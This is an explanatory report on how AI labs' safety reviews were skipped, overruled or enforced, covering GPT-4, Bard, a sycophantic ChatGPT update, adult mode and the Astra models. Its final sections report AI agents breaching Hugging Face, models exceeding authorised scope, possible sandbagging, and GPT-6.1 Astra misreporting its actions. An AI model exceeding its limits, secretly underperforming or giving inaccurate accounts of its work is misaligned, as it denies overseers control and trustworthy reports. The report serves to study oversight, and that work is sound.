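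It isn't clear how long testers had with the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2026, so we can't say whether safety staff got more time than they did for GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI did change when some of the work happens. Under the rules that Mia Glaese described in August 2026, researchers can't continue until their training runs comply. This gives safety staff much more power than a promise of more time would, but only during training. Staff who want another two weeks with a finished model still have to persuade the company's leaders.

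## Releases that skipped or nearly skipped review

Even a one-week review can change a launch if someone carries it out. For GPT-4, that was the job of the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that OpenAI ran with Microsoft and that was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Between late 2022 and late 2023, Microsoft bypassed the panel once, and Sam Altman reportedly gave colleagues wrong information about it twice.

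Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies set up the panel's procedures in 2021. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Staff then prepared detailed records for the panel, covering the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft said the companies had used this process for several advanced models, including GPT-4, and that Microsoft ran its own safety review of each product afterwards.

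Much of the evidence about what happened in practice comes from a trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI whose company xAI competes with it, had sued, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. His lawyers wanted to show that Altman couldn't be trusted, so they questioned former directors and employees about safety reviews.

### Three features and one approval

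In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises the story, which comes from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who drew on insiders' accounts.

There is no sign that OpenAI released the other two features before the panel approved them, so this may not have been a skipped review. Altman may also have been careless or badly briefed. But the directors relied on him to tell them what the panel had decided. If Toner hadn't found out, they would have had no reason to ask about the two unapproved features.

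The directors knew even less about ChatGPT. Altman did not tell them about the decision to launch it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but TechCrunch's account matches hers.

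### Microsoft's test in India

In 2022 Microsoft gave some Bing users in India results from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Microsoft had helped design the panel's procedure but did not get the panel's approval first, and it did not admit this for well over a year.

In February 2023, users in the United States complained about strange and hostile replies from the new Bing chatbot. Semafor found that testers in India had posted similar complaints on a Microsoft forum the year before. The chatbot had told one tester that she was "irrelevant and doomed", and another tester wrote that Microsoft should remove it or fix it completely. Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin had claimed there was "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. In a statement that did not mention GPT-4, Microsoft said it had been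 testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models".

Daniel Kokotajlo brought up the test in June 2024, when he and other current and former employees published their Right to Warn letter. He told the New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing had contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that he had been told Microsoft did not have the panel's approval (Roose, 2024). Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this and said the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI models. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the panel had approved it.

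After the article came out, Shaw reversed the denial. He said that "after more research" Microsoft had found that Bing did run "a small flight", a limited test that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. The panel had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

Microsoft's admission is strong evidence, because the company had no reason to make it unless it was true. It also weakens Platformer's criticism of the Right to Warn signatories, because Kokotajlo's one specific allegation was right, even though he had only heard about the missing approval from others. Microsoft, which ran the test, had gotten the facts wrong.

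Microsoft's other statements are hard to reconcile. Shaw's first statement referred to a predecessor of the panel in early 2023, but Microsoft had told the British government that the joint panel's procedures dated from 2021. In the same document, Microsoft described extensive red-teaming before the limited preview of Bing Chat and a gradual release to catch problems early, but did not mention the Indian test.

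We don't know how many people saw GPT-4's answers in the test, or whether GPT-4 or an older model wrote the replies that upset the Indian testers. Kokotajlo also said that the panel learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. Microsoft confirmed the late approval but not the panel's reasons for it. By then, refusing would have meant asking Microsoft to withdraw something it was already using, which is much harder than asking it to wait.

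OpenAI may not have had much control over Microsoft. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI advised Microsoft to move slowly with GPT-4 in Bing, and that Microsoft went ahead despite warnings about inaccurate and strange answers. Even if OpenAI's safety staff persuaded their own executives to delay a model, a partner could still release it.

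### A small risk and a bad precedent

OpenAI's directors learned about the Indian test from an employee, not from Altman. According to New Yorker reporting quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, the employee pulled the director Tasha McCauley aside as she left a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. The employee couldn't undo the test, but did inform someone with power over the chief executive. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said of the episode that "it just was kind of completely ignored".

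Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its AGI readiness team, testified about the test at the 2026 trial. TechCrunch reports that she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but thought the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" and to have safety processes that people could rely on. Musk's side had called her as a witness, but under cross-examination she conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

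A small test of a fairly harmless model may not have needed a full review, but the companies could have written an exemption for small tests into the procedure, so that staff knew when to expect a review. When a company skips a required review because the people in charge feel sure that a model is safe, it is relying on the judgement that the review was supposed to check. The rules are also easy to follow for a small test, and if Microsoft wouldn't wait for approval then, safety staff had little reason to expect it to wait when a major product was at stake.

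### Was GPT-4 Turbo reviewed?

The evidence is better for an episode in 2023, because Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described it under oath. In a recorded deposition played in court on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the panel. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth.

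Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel. She testified that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing", and called this a "misalignment". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the panel. She does not name the model in her quoted answers, but *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that The New Yorker identified it as GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4.

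Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the story differently the next day. According to Piedmont Exedra, he contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. The two accounts compare as follows:

| Question | Murati's sworn testimony | Molo's contention |
|---|---|---|
| Did Altman say the model needed no review? | Yes | Yes |
| Was he right? | No | No |
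| Did the panel review the model? | Yes, because Murati made sure of it | No |

Murati's account deserves much more weight because she was describing, under oath, something she had done herself. Her account does make her look conscientious, but most of her testimony hurt Altman, and she could have hurt him more by saying that the model was released without any review.

Molo, who was not testifying, asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume his version was true and give an opinion. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was charging Musk's side $1,500 an hour, and it was not his job to establish whether the review had happened, so his answer is not evidence that Molo's version is true.

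Both accounts could be partly right if the panel finished its review after the release. Murati's reported testimony doesn't include the date of the review or the panel's decision. On the present evidence, OpenAI nearly skipped a review of GPT-4 Turbo, but there is no good evidence that it skipped one.

Murati established that Altman's account differed from Kwon's, and she believed Kwon, but the evidence doesn't prove that Altman lied to her. He might have invented the exemption, or he might have misunderstood something Kwon had said. Either way, the panel would not have reviewed the model if Murati had taken Altman's word for it.

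Altman testified on 12 May. Musk's lawyers used the evidence of Murati, Toner and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, to attack Altman's credibility. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes his answer, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." That defends his character but doesn't explain what he told Murati. OpenAI argued more broadly that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk did have a lot to gain, since he was seeking tens of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company.

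The jury had to consider whether OpenAI had betrayed a charity, so its verdict would not settle whether the panel reviewed GPT-4 Turbo before release.

### Why Murati's check worked

Murati succeeded with one conversation and a decision of her own. Her rank helped most, because as chief technology officer she could send the model to the panel herself without first persuading a manager who wanted to launch it. Kokotajlo heard that Microsoft had skipped a review, but he worked on governance and had no authority over Bing.

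She could also directly ask the lawyer whose department had supposedly granted the exemption. A junior safety researcher who hears from the chief executive that the lawyers have approved something is unlikely to call the general counsel to check. Even if she does, he may not feel free to tell her that the chief executive is wrong.

Murati could check Altman's statement because the review procedure was written down. OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in advance that certain models needed a review, so a lawyer could say whether he was right about the rule. If the panel had met only when executives felt worried, she would have had to argue with Altman about how dangerous the model was. That argument would have been harder to win, because he was her boss and there was no fixed answer to look up.

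But nothing in Murati's account suggests that the procedure required anyone to confirm an exemption. She checked because she already doubted Altman. Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that when Murati was asked whether by the autumn of 2023 she found him candid, truthful and honest with her, she paused for a long time and said "not always". A more trusting executive might have let the model through. OpenAI could have closed this gap by requiring the general counsel to put every exemption in writing and send it to the panel.

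This is only modest evidence that safety staff had influence. Murati ran OpenAI's technology, including its products, and safety was one of her many responsibilities. She didn't testify that safety staff asked her to step in, or that the review changed the model or its release date. The following May, according to Kahn and colleagues' source, she refused the safety teams' request for more time to test GPT-4o.

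### How the episodes led to Altman's dismissal

The directors voted to dismiss Altman on 16 November 2023. They said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work. They were reluctant to say more. TechCrunch describes the Indian test as one of the warning signs that led to the decision, and Hagey's account includes both the test and the three GPT-4 features.

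GPT-4 Turbo probably also contributed to Altman's ouster, through Murati. Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever supplied the documents behind the decision, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Sutskever, who was a director and chief scientist, wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

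The directors' other complaints had little to do with model safety. They were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he didn't benefit from it. TechCrunch also reports that he lied to one director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's safety policy. Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related".

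The directors' complaints all involved their dependence on Altman for information. McCauley testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The directors could tolerate some mistakes in a report about a fund or a feature, but they couldn't supervise releases if they had to check everything he told them about the safety reviews. It would therefore be misleading to say that they dismissed him to stop a dangerous launch.

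### His return within days

After the board dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman as chairman, the remaining directors were Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora (Fortune, 2023). They made Murati interim chief executive and hoped she would calm the employees.

According to a passage from Hagey's book that the blogger manton (2025) quotes, the directors felt they could not properly explain Altman's dismissal without revealing that Murati had provided some of the most detailed evidence of his failings as a manager. Murati then led her colleagues in a revolt against the directors. At one meeting, she and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the whole executive team would quit if they did neither.

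Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". But according to the summary of the trial evidence that reports Toner's testimony, Murati had privately supported the dismissal at first, while also talking to Altman about coming back. She may have wanted the directors to restrain him without destroying the company. She could also have held several views over those few days, and witnesses on both sides had reasons to emphasise the ones that suited them.

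More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. They had a financial reason to want stability, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares. McCauley also testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft worked to bring Altman back. Fortune (2024) reports that he returned within days and that D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat.

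The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make the dismissal last once the executives, most of the staff and the main investor opposed it. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a board to enforce safety reviews, because a chief executive who knows that his staff will leave with him has less to fear from the directors.

The directors might have won a smaller fight. They could have required the panel to send its decisions straight to them, or ordered OpenAI to hold back any feature that lacked approval. Neither demand would have threatened the employees' shares or left the company without a leader. The directors might also have done better if they had talked to the staff about Microsoft's test in India and the GPT-4 features. Employees already knew about the test, so the directors could have discussed it without identifying Murati as a source.

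Altman's return probably made such demands less likely. Campbell testified that she was concerned because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. McCauley told the court that what happened at OpenAI was a reason for stronger government regulation, and said it was "very suboptimal" for such decisions to depend on one chief executive.

OpenAI commissioned an inquiry into Altman's dismissal. According to thezvi's summary of the New Yorker's reporting, the inquiry focused on whether Altman might have committed a crime, and OpenAI released no report. Jurors heard Murati's account of the GPT-4 Turbo review two and a half years after the dismissal, and only because a competitor had sued OpenAI.

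## Objections raised before launch and overruled

Even after a review, the people who decide on a launch can overrule objections, as Google did with its chatbot Bard in March 2023 and OpenAI did with an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI also went ahead at first with a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT despite objections, then shelved it. The objectors feared ordinary harms, such as false answers and unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, rather than weapons or hacking. Safety staff might expect to have more success raising such harms, because they are easier to demonstrate.

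### An update that flattered users

OpenAI regularly changes the model behind ChatGPT without giving it a new name. The version of GPT-4o that it released on 24 and 25 April 2025 was sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

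A week later, OpenAI explained its mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before an update, staff ran automated tests of ability and personality, safety tests, and hands-on sessions they called "vibe checks". They then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing its results with the old version's. A bad safety result could block a release, but the blocking tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy.

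*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the objection in more detail, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Staff called the new version HH. In the A/B test, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check and said that HH felt off, that it was too eager to keep people talking, and that its praise was over the top. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, though neither account names who made the final decision.

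OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, although some said the model "felt" slightly off. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the testers were clearer with one another than in their formal feedback. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the testers had instructions to focus on tone and style but none about sycophancy. The people making the launch decision may therefore never have seen the specific concern about sycophancy.

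### Why the numbers counted for more

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". In that framing, the testers had to prove that the update was bad without any numbers. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, estimates that a company checks something like hundreds of signals before a release. It points out that odd models are common and can be very hard to diagnose, so relying on a feeling seems risky.

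The A/B test numbers were misleading because of how OpenAI had trained the model. The company had started rewarding it for answers that got a thumbs-up from users, who tend to favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It then judged the A/B test partly by counting thumbs-up, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery was bound to do well. The testers' judgement was one of the few checks that didn't depend on whether users felt pleased.

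The day OpenAI published its review, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks (Willison, 2025). He is right about this update, but one case doesn't show that executives should always follow a tester's hunch. The public heard about this hunch because it was correct. OpenAI hasn't said how often the Model Behavior team felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If that had happened several times, the company had some reason to discount the team's unease.

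OpenAI could have kept the existing version for another week and tested whether HH was more sycophantic. Someone could have given both versions a hundred bad business ideas and counted how often each praised them. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own. This counts somewhat against the argument that safety staff do well when they offer a practical remedy, because a short delay would have done OpenAI little harm. But HH also brought people back to ChatGPT more often, which the product team cared about a great deal.

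### After the flattery

Users complained at once. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so a very large number could have used HH in those few days.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to change its rules. It said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, and would block launches on testers' judgement even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes. Under these rules, testers' concerns can stop an update without supporting metrics, but testers still have to convince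 whoever approves the launch that those concerns matter.

The scandal proved the testers right, but the version that OpenAI restored, called GG, was sycophantic too, though less so. Sam Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because it didn't want to lose the model's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI didn't release a less validating default model until August, when it launched GPT-5.

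The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. By November 2025 OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, which allege that it is to blame for the deaths. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself that April. According to the Times, ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline to him but also discouraged him from sharing his intentions with his family. Not all these cases can be attributed to HH, which was public for only a few days. Raine, for instance, had been talking to ChatGPT about suicide since March. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

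### Bard and the missing recommendation

Google's staff had much more specific complaints about Bard. Google had earlier withheld a similar chatbot from the public because it seemed too risky, but ChatGPT's success changed its leaders' minds. In December 2022 they declared a "code red", and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) relayed a report that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessments of potential harm. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told research and safety executives that releasing AI was the company's priority. Jen Gennai, who directed the Responsible Innovation group that reviewed products for harm, recalled his message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times report carried by Communications Today, quotes her remark from a recording.

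Google scored each product on several measures of readiness, and that December Gennai prepared her staff for compromises on some of them. She told them that engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety, but that 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. This comes from *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees.

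Shortly before launching Bard, Google asked employees to try it. One called it "a pathological liar". Another said it regularly gave plane-landing advice that would lead to a crash, and a third said its scuba-diving advice could kill someone. In February an employee wrote to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many of them agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

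In March, two of Gennai's reviewers formally recommended blocking Bard's release because they judged that it wasn't ready, despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources also said she overruled the evaluation.

Gennai disputes much of this. She told the Times she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and had in fact added risks to the analysis. She also said the reviewers weren't supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment. She told Bloomberg in a statement that the decision wasn't hers alone. She had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, and they had approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

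We can't judge whether she played down the risks without seeing both versions of the document. But in her reply she didn't deny removing the recommendation, and she gave a reason for doing so. The senior leaders may therefore have read a list of dangers without learning that the two people who compiled it wanted to stop the launch. OpenAI's directors similarly relied on Altman to tell them what the Deployment Safety Board had approved, though at Google the information passed through the head of the reviewers' own group.

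Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March 2023 and said it had made the release a limited experiment because of its internal debates. If so, the objectors partly succeeded by getting a restricted launch. But employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided by December that the public might forgive flawed products if the company called them "experiments". The reviewers submitted their evaluation three months later, so it can't have prompted that idea, though it may have contributed to the extra guardrails.

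Thousands of testers gave feedback on Bard before its launch, a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2023). The launch went better than the harshest testers had feared. In a review published by Fortune (2023), a journalist found Bard deliberately tame and free of the disturbing behaviour other chatbots had shown. The complaint about accuracy was better founded. Fortune (2023) reported that in July Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK, said Bard was "not really the place that you go to search for specific information" and encouraged people to check its answers with Google's search engine.

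According to the Times, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned in 2022 that the technology behind its planned Bing chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023 and laid off the remaining members of one of its ethics teams in mid-March. Sam Schillace, a technology executive at the company, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Natasha Crampton, who ran responsible AI at Microsoft, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that the company's commitment was unchanged.

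### The erotic chatbot that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's staff argued about erotic chatbots before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 one of the company's customers was Replika, an app for creating chatbot companions, and many of its users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She thought it was risky to let Replika use it, while some colleagues thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

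Altman announced in October 2025 that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations from December, saying that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". When critics objected, he replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). Many staff and executives had not known that he would promise this, according to Futurism, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. They could therefore object only after he had promised it publicly.

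Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the plan for ChatGPT's "Adult Mode". The fullest account of her concerns, Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed 'Adult Mode' for alleged discrimination* (2026), says only that she feared for users' well-being and children's safety. In January 2026 OpenAI also briefed its council on well-being and AI, eight outside experts it had chosen. They unanimously opposed the feature, The Decoder reports. They thought it could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get around the age checks. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it planned to go ahead.

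The experts were right to doubt the age checks. At one point OpenAI's system was mistaking about 12% of minors for adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Those minors could have reached the erotic material without trying to cheat.

OpenAI missed the December date for adult mode. That month Altman told employees in a memo to concentrate on ChatGPT's core features through the first quarter of 2026, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout*. In March OpenAI postponed adult mode again. Tom’s Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson saying the company wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now". On 26 March OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported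 in September that the feature still had no launch date.

An objection that a company has overruled can therefore prevail later, though it is hard to say how much the objectors had to do with it. Reports based on the Financial Times offer several causes:

- **Opposition.** Criticism from investors and resistance among employees were decisive, according to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*.
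- **Technical trouble.** Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that OpenAI struggled to train models that had previously avoided erotica, and to keep illegal content out of the results.
- **A change of strategy.** OpenAI was concentrating on its main products and on business customers, writes Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. It had closed Sora, its video generator, earlier in the same week.

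The closure of Sora is good evidence that the change of strategy was real. But Business Today (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it would do long-term research on the effects of erotic chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the product. A company that was merely short of engineers wouldn't need that research, so the worry about dependence probably influenced the decision. Investors had their own reasons to be nervous, because users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, had recently caused a scandal by making sexualised images of real people, and OpenAI was already facing the lawsuits over suicides.

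OpenAI had already dismissed Beiermeister in January, after a leave of absence. The company says she discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, which she denies, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. OpenAI also denies that the dismissal was related to concerns she had raised, TechSpot reports. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI punished her for objecting. Whatever the reason, colleagues who also opposed the feature may have taken her dismissal as a warning.

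### How the objections differed

| | Flattery update | Bard | Adult mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the objection specific? | Vague, according to OpenAI; clearer, according to employees | Yes: false and dangerous answers | Yes: emotional dependence and access by minors |
| Did it come with measurements? | No | Examples, but no reported error rate | Yes, for the age checks |
| How early was it? | Just before release | Weeks before release | Months before any release, but after Altman's promise |
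| Did someone senior back it? | Nobody known | No; the head of the reviewers' group passed on an altered evaluation | Yes: a vice president, and later investors |
| What happened? | Released, then withdrawn within days | Released to some users as an experiment | Delayed, then shelved |

The objection to adult mode was the strongest in nearly every respect, and it is the only one that preceded a cancelled launch. This fits Rohin Shah's claim that bad enough test results stop a launch, since the testers who objected to flattery had no measurements to support them, and the measurements OpenAI did have favored launching. Bard's testers gave specific examples that anyone could understand, but that wasn't enough by itself, because Google's leaders could treat false answers as a fault that every chatbot shared and add a disclaimer.

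The companies also had different amounts to lose. Google had no other public chatbot to compete with ChatGPT, so holding Bard back would have been expensive. OpenAI could drop adult mode and still sell everything else, just as it had earlier held back GPT-4o's voice feature while launching the rest of the model. Of the three launches, the flattery update was the one where a delay had the least to lose, but OpenAI released it anyway, so potential losses can't be the whole explanation. The decision-makers apparently didn't believe the update had a serious problem.

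Adult mode's opponents also had more time because OpenAI first postponed the feature to work on other parts of ChatGPT. During those months, the outside experts voted against it and investors grew worried. If Altman had kept to his December date, the experts would have been asking OpenAI in January to withdraw a feature its customers were already using.

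## Releases that were delayed, restricted or cancelled

OpenAI gave up one ChatGPT feature when it shelved adult mode. A company usually loses much more by holding back a whole model, though that was not yet true when OpenAI first did so in 2019.

### GPT-2's nine months

GPT-2 was an early language model that could extend a piece of text into a passable news story. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and send spam. It released a larger version in May, a still larger one in August and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

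During the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI's policy staff, including Miles Brundage, studied how people might misuse the model. OpenAI had no product built on GPT-2 and no paying customers waiting for it, so it had little to lose by waiting. The staged release is therefore weak evidence of whether a company would delay a commercial launch.

### The breach and the training pauses

OpenAI made two much more expensive decisions in 2026, both after a serious accident. In July, its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of the training of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. It used the time to better isolate its training systems and expand its monitoring of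 them. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training its top models on tasks that involve outside tools, according to the Free Press Journal. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that the company promised to resume only after improving its safeguards, including test systems secure enough to contain the models and live monitoring of their activity. OpenAI had resumed by mid-November, after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

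Neither pause in itself changed a launch. A model may have no release date when its training is paused, and the company may make up the lost time later. The first pause could have delayed GPT-6 Astra's launch by up to two weeks, but OpenAI is not known to have missed an earlier launch date.

### GPT-6 Astra without its strongest hacking features

On 1 September OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the Critical level in hacking. Under the Preparedness Framework, this roughly means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI began the launch two days later. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that customers could use the model for defensive work, such as checking code for weaknesses, but that OpenAI had blocked it from creating exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw.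 Trusted users in the Daybreak programme would eventually get more advanced abilities.

Almost everyone else got the rest of the model quickly. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that the rollout started with a limited set of organisations and would reach paying ChatGPT customers over the following days. The company had also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users OpenAI flagged as potentially high-risk.

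The framework already required safeguards for a Critical model, so safety staff didn't have to persuade anyone that Astra needed them. They may still have had to argue about which safeguards were adequate.

A few months earlier, Anthropic had similarly restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. By June it had expanded the group to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In the meantime, members of a Discord chat group got in by guessing the model's web address and using a contractor's access. Restricting a release reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, but it depends on the company keeping everyone else out.

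It also does little about models that cause harm without anyone asking them to, which OpenAI named as a separate danger with Astra. The company relied heavily on the model's own behaviour to guard against this, with monitoring as a second layer. After the Hugging Face breach, it built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when OpenAI tested it without the safeguards that customers' versions have, while Astra never did.

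That result is impressive, but OpenAI designed the test, and other findings made it less reassuring. According to Transformer, OpenAI admitted in the system card that if Astra secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that the model was doing this on safety-related tasks it didn't like. A model that can hide its abilities might also behave better in a test than it does for customers.

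Williams, a member of OpenAI's safety staff, expressed serious doubts about Astra as the company released it. But he isn't reported to have asked OpenAI to hold it back, so this doesn't count as an overruled objection.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, the company confirmed that it had cancelled the release. The Wall Street Journal had reported this earlier that day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

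GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for how it told users about its work. In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also tended to continue past the limits of its task without checking back. The Free Press Journal adds that the model reportedly tried to use external tools in unsafe ways.

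These faults matter more in a model that people can leave to work alone, because they have to rely on it to follow its instructions and to report when it hasn't.

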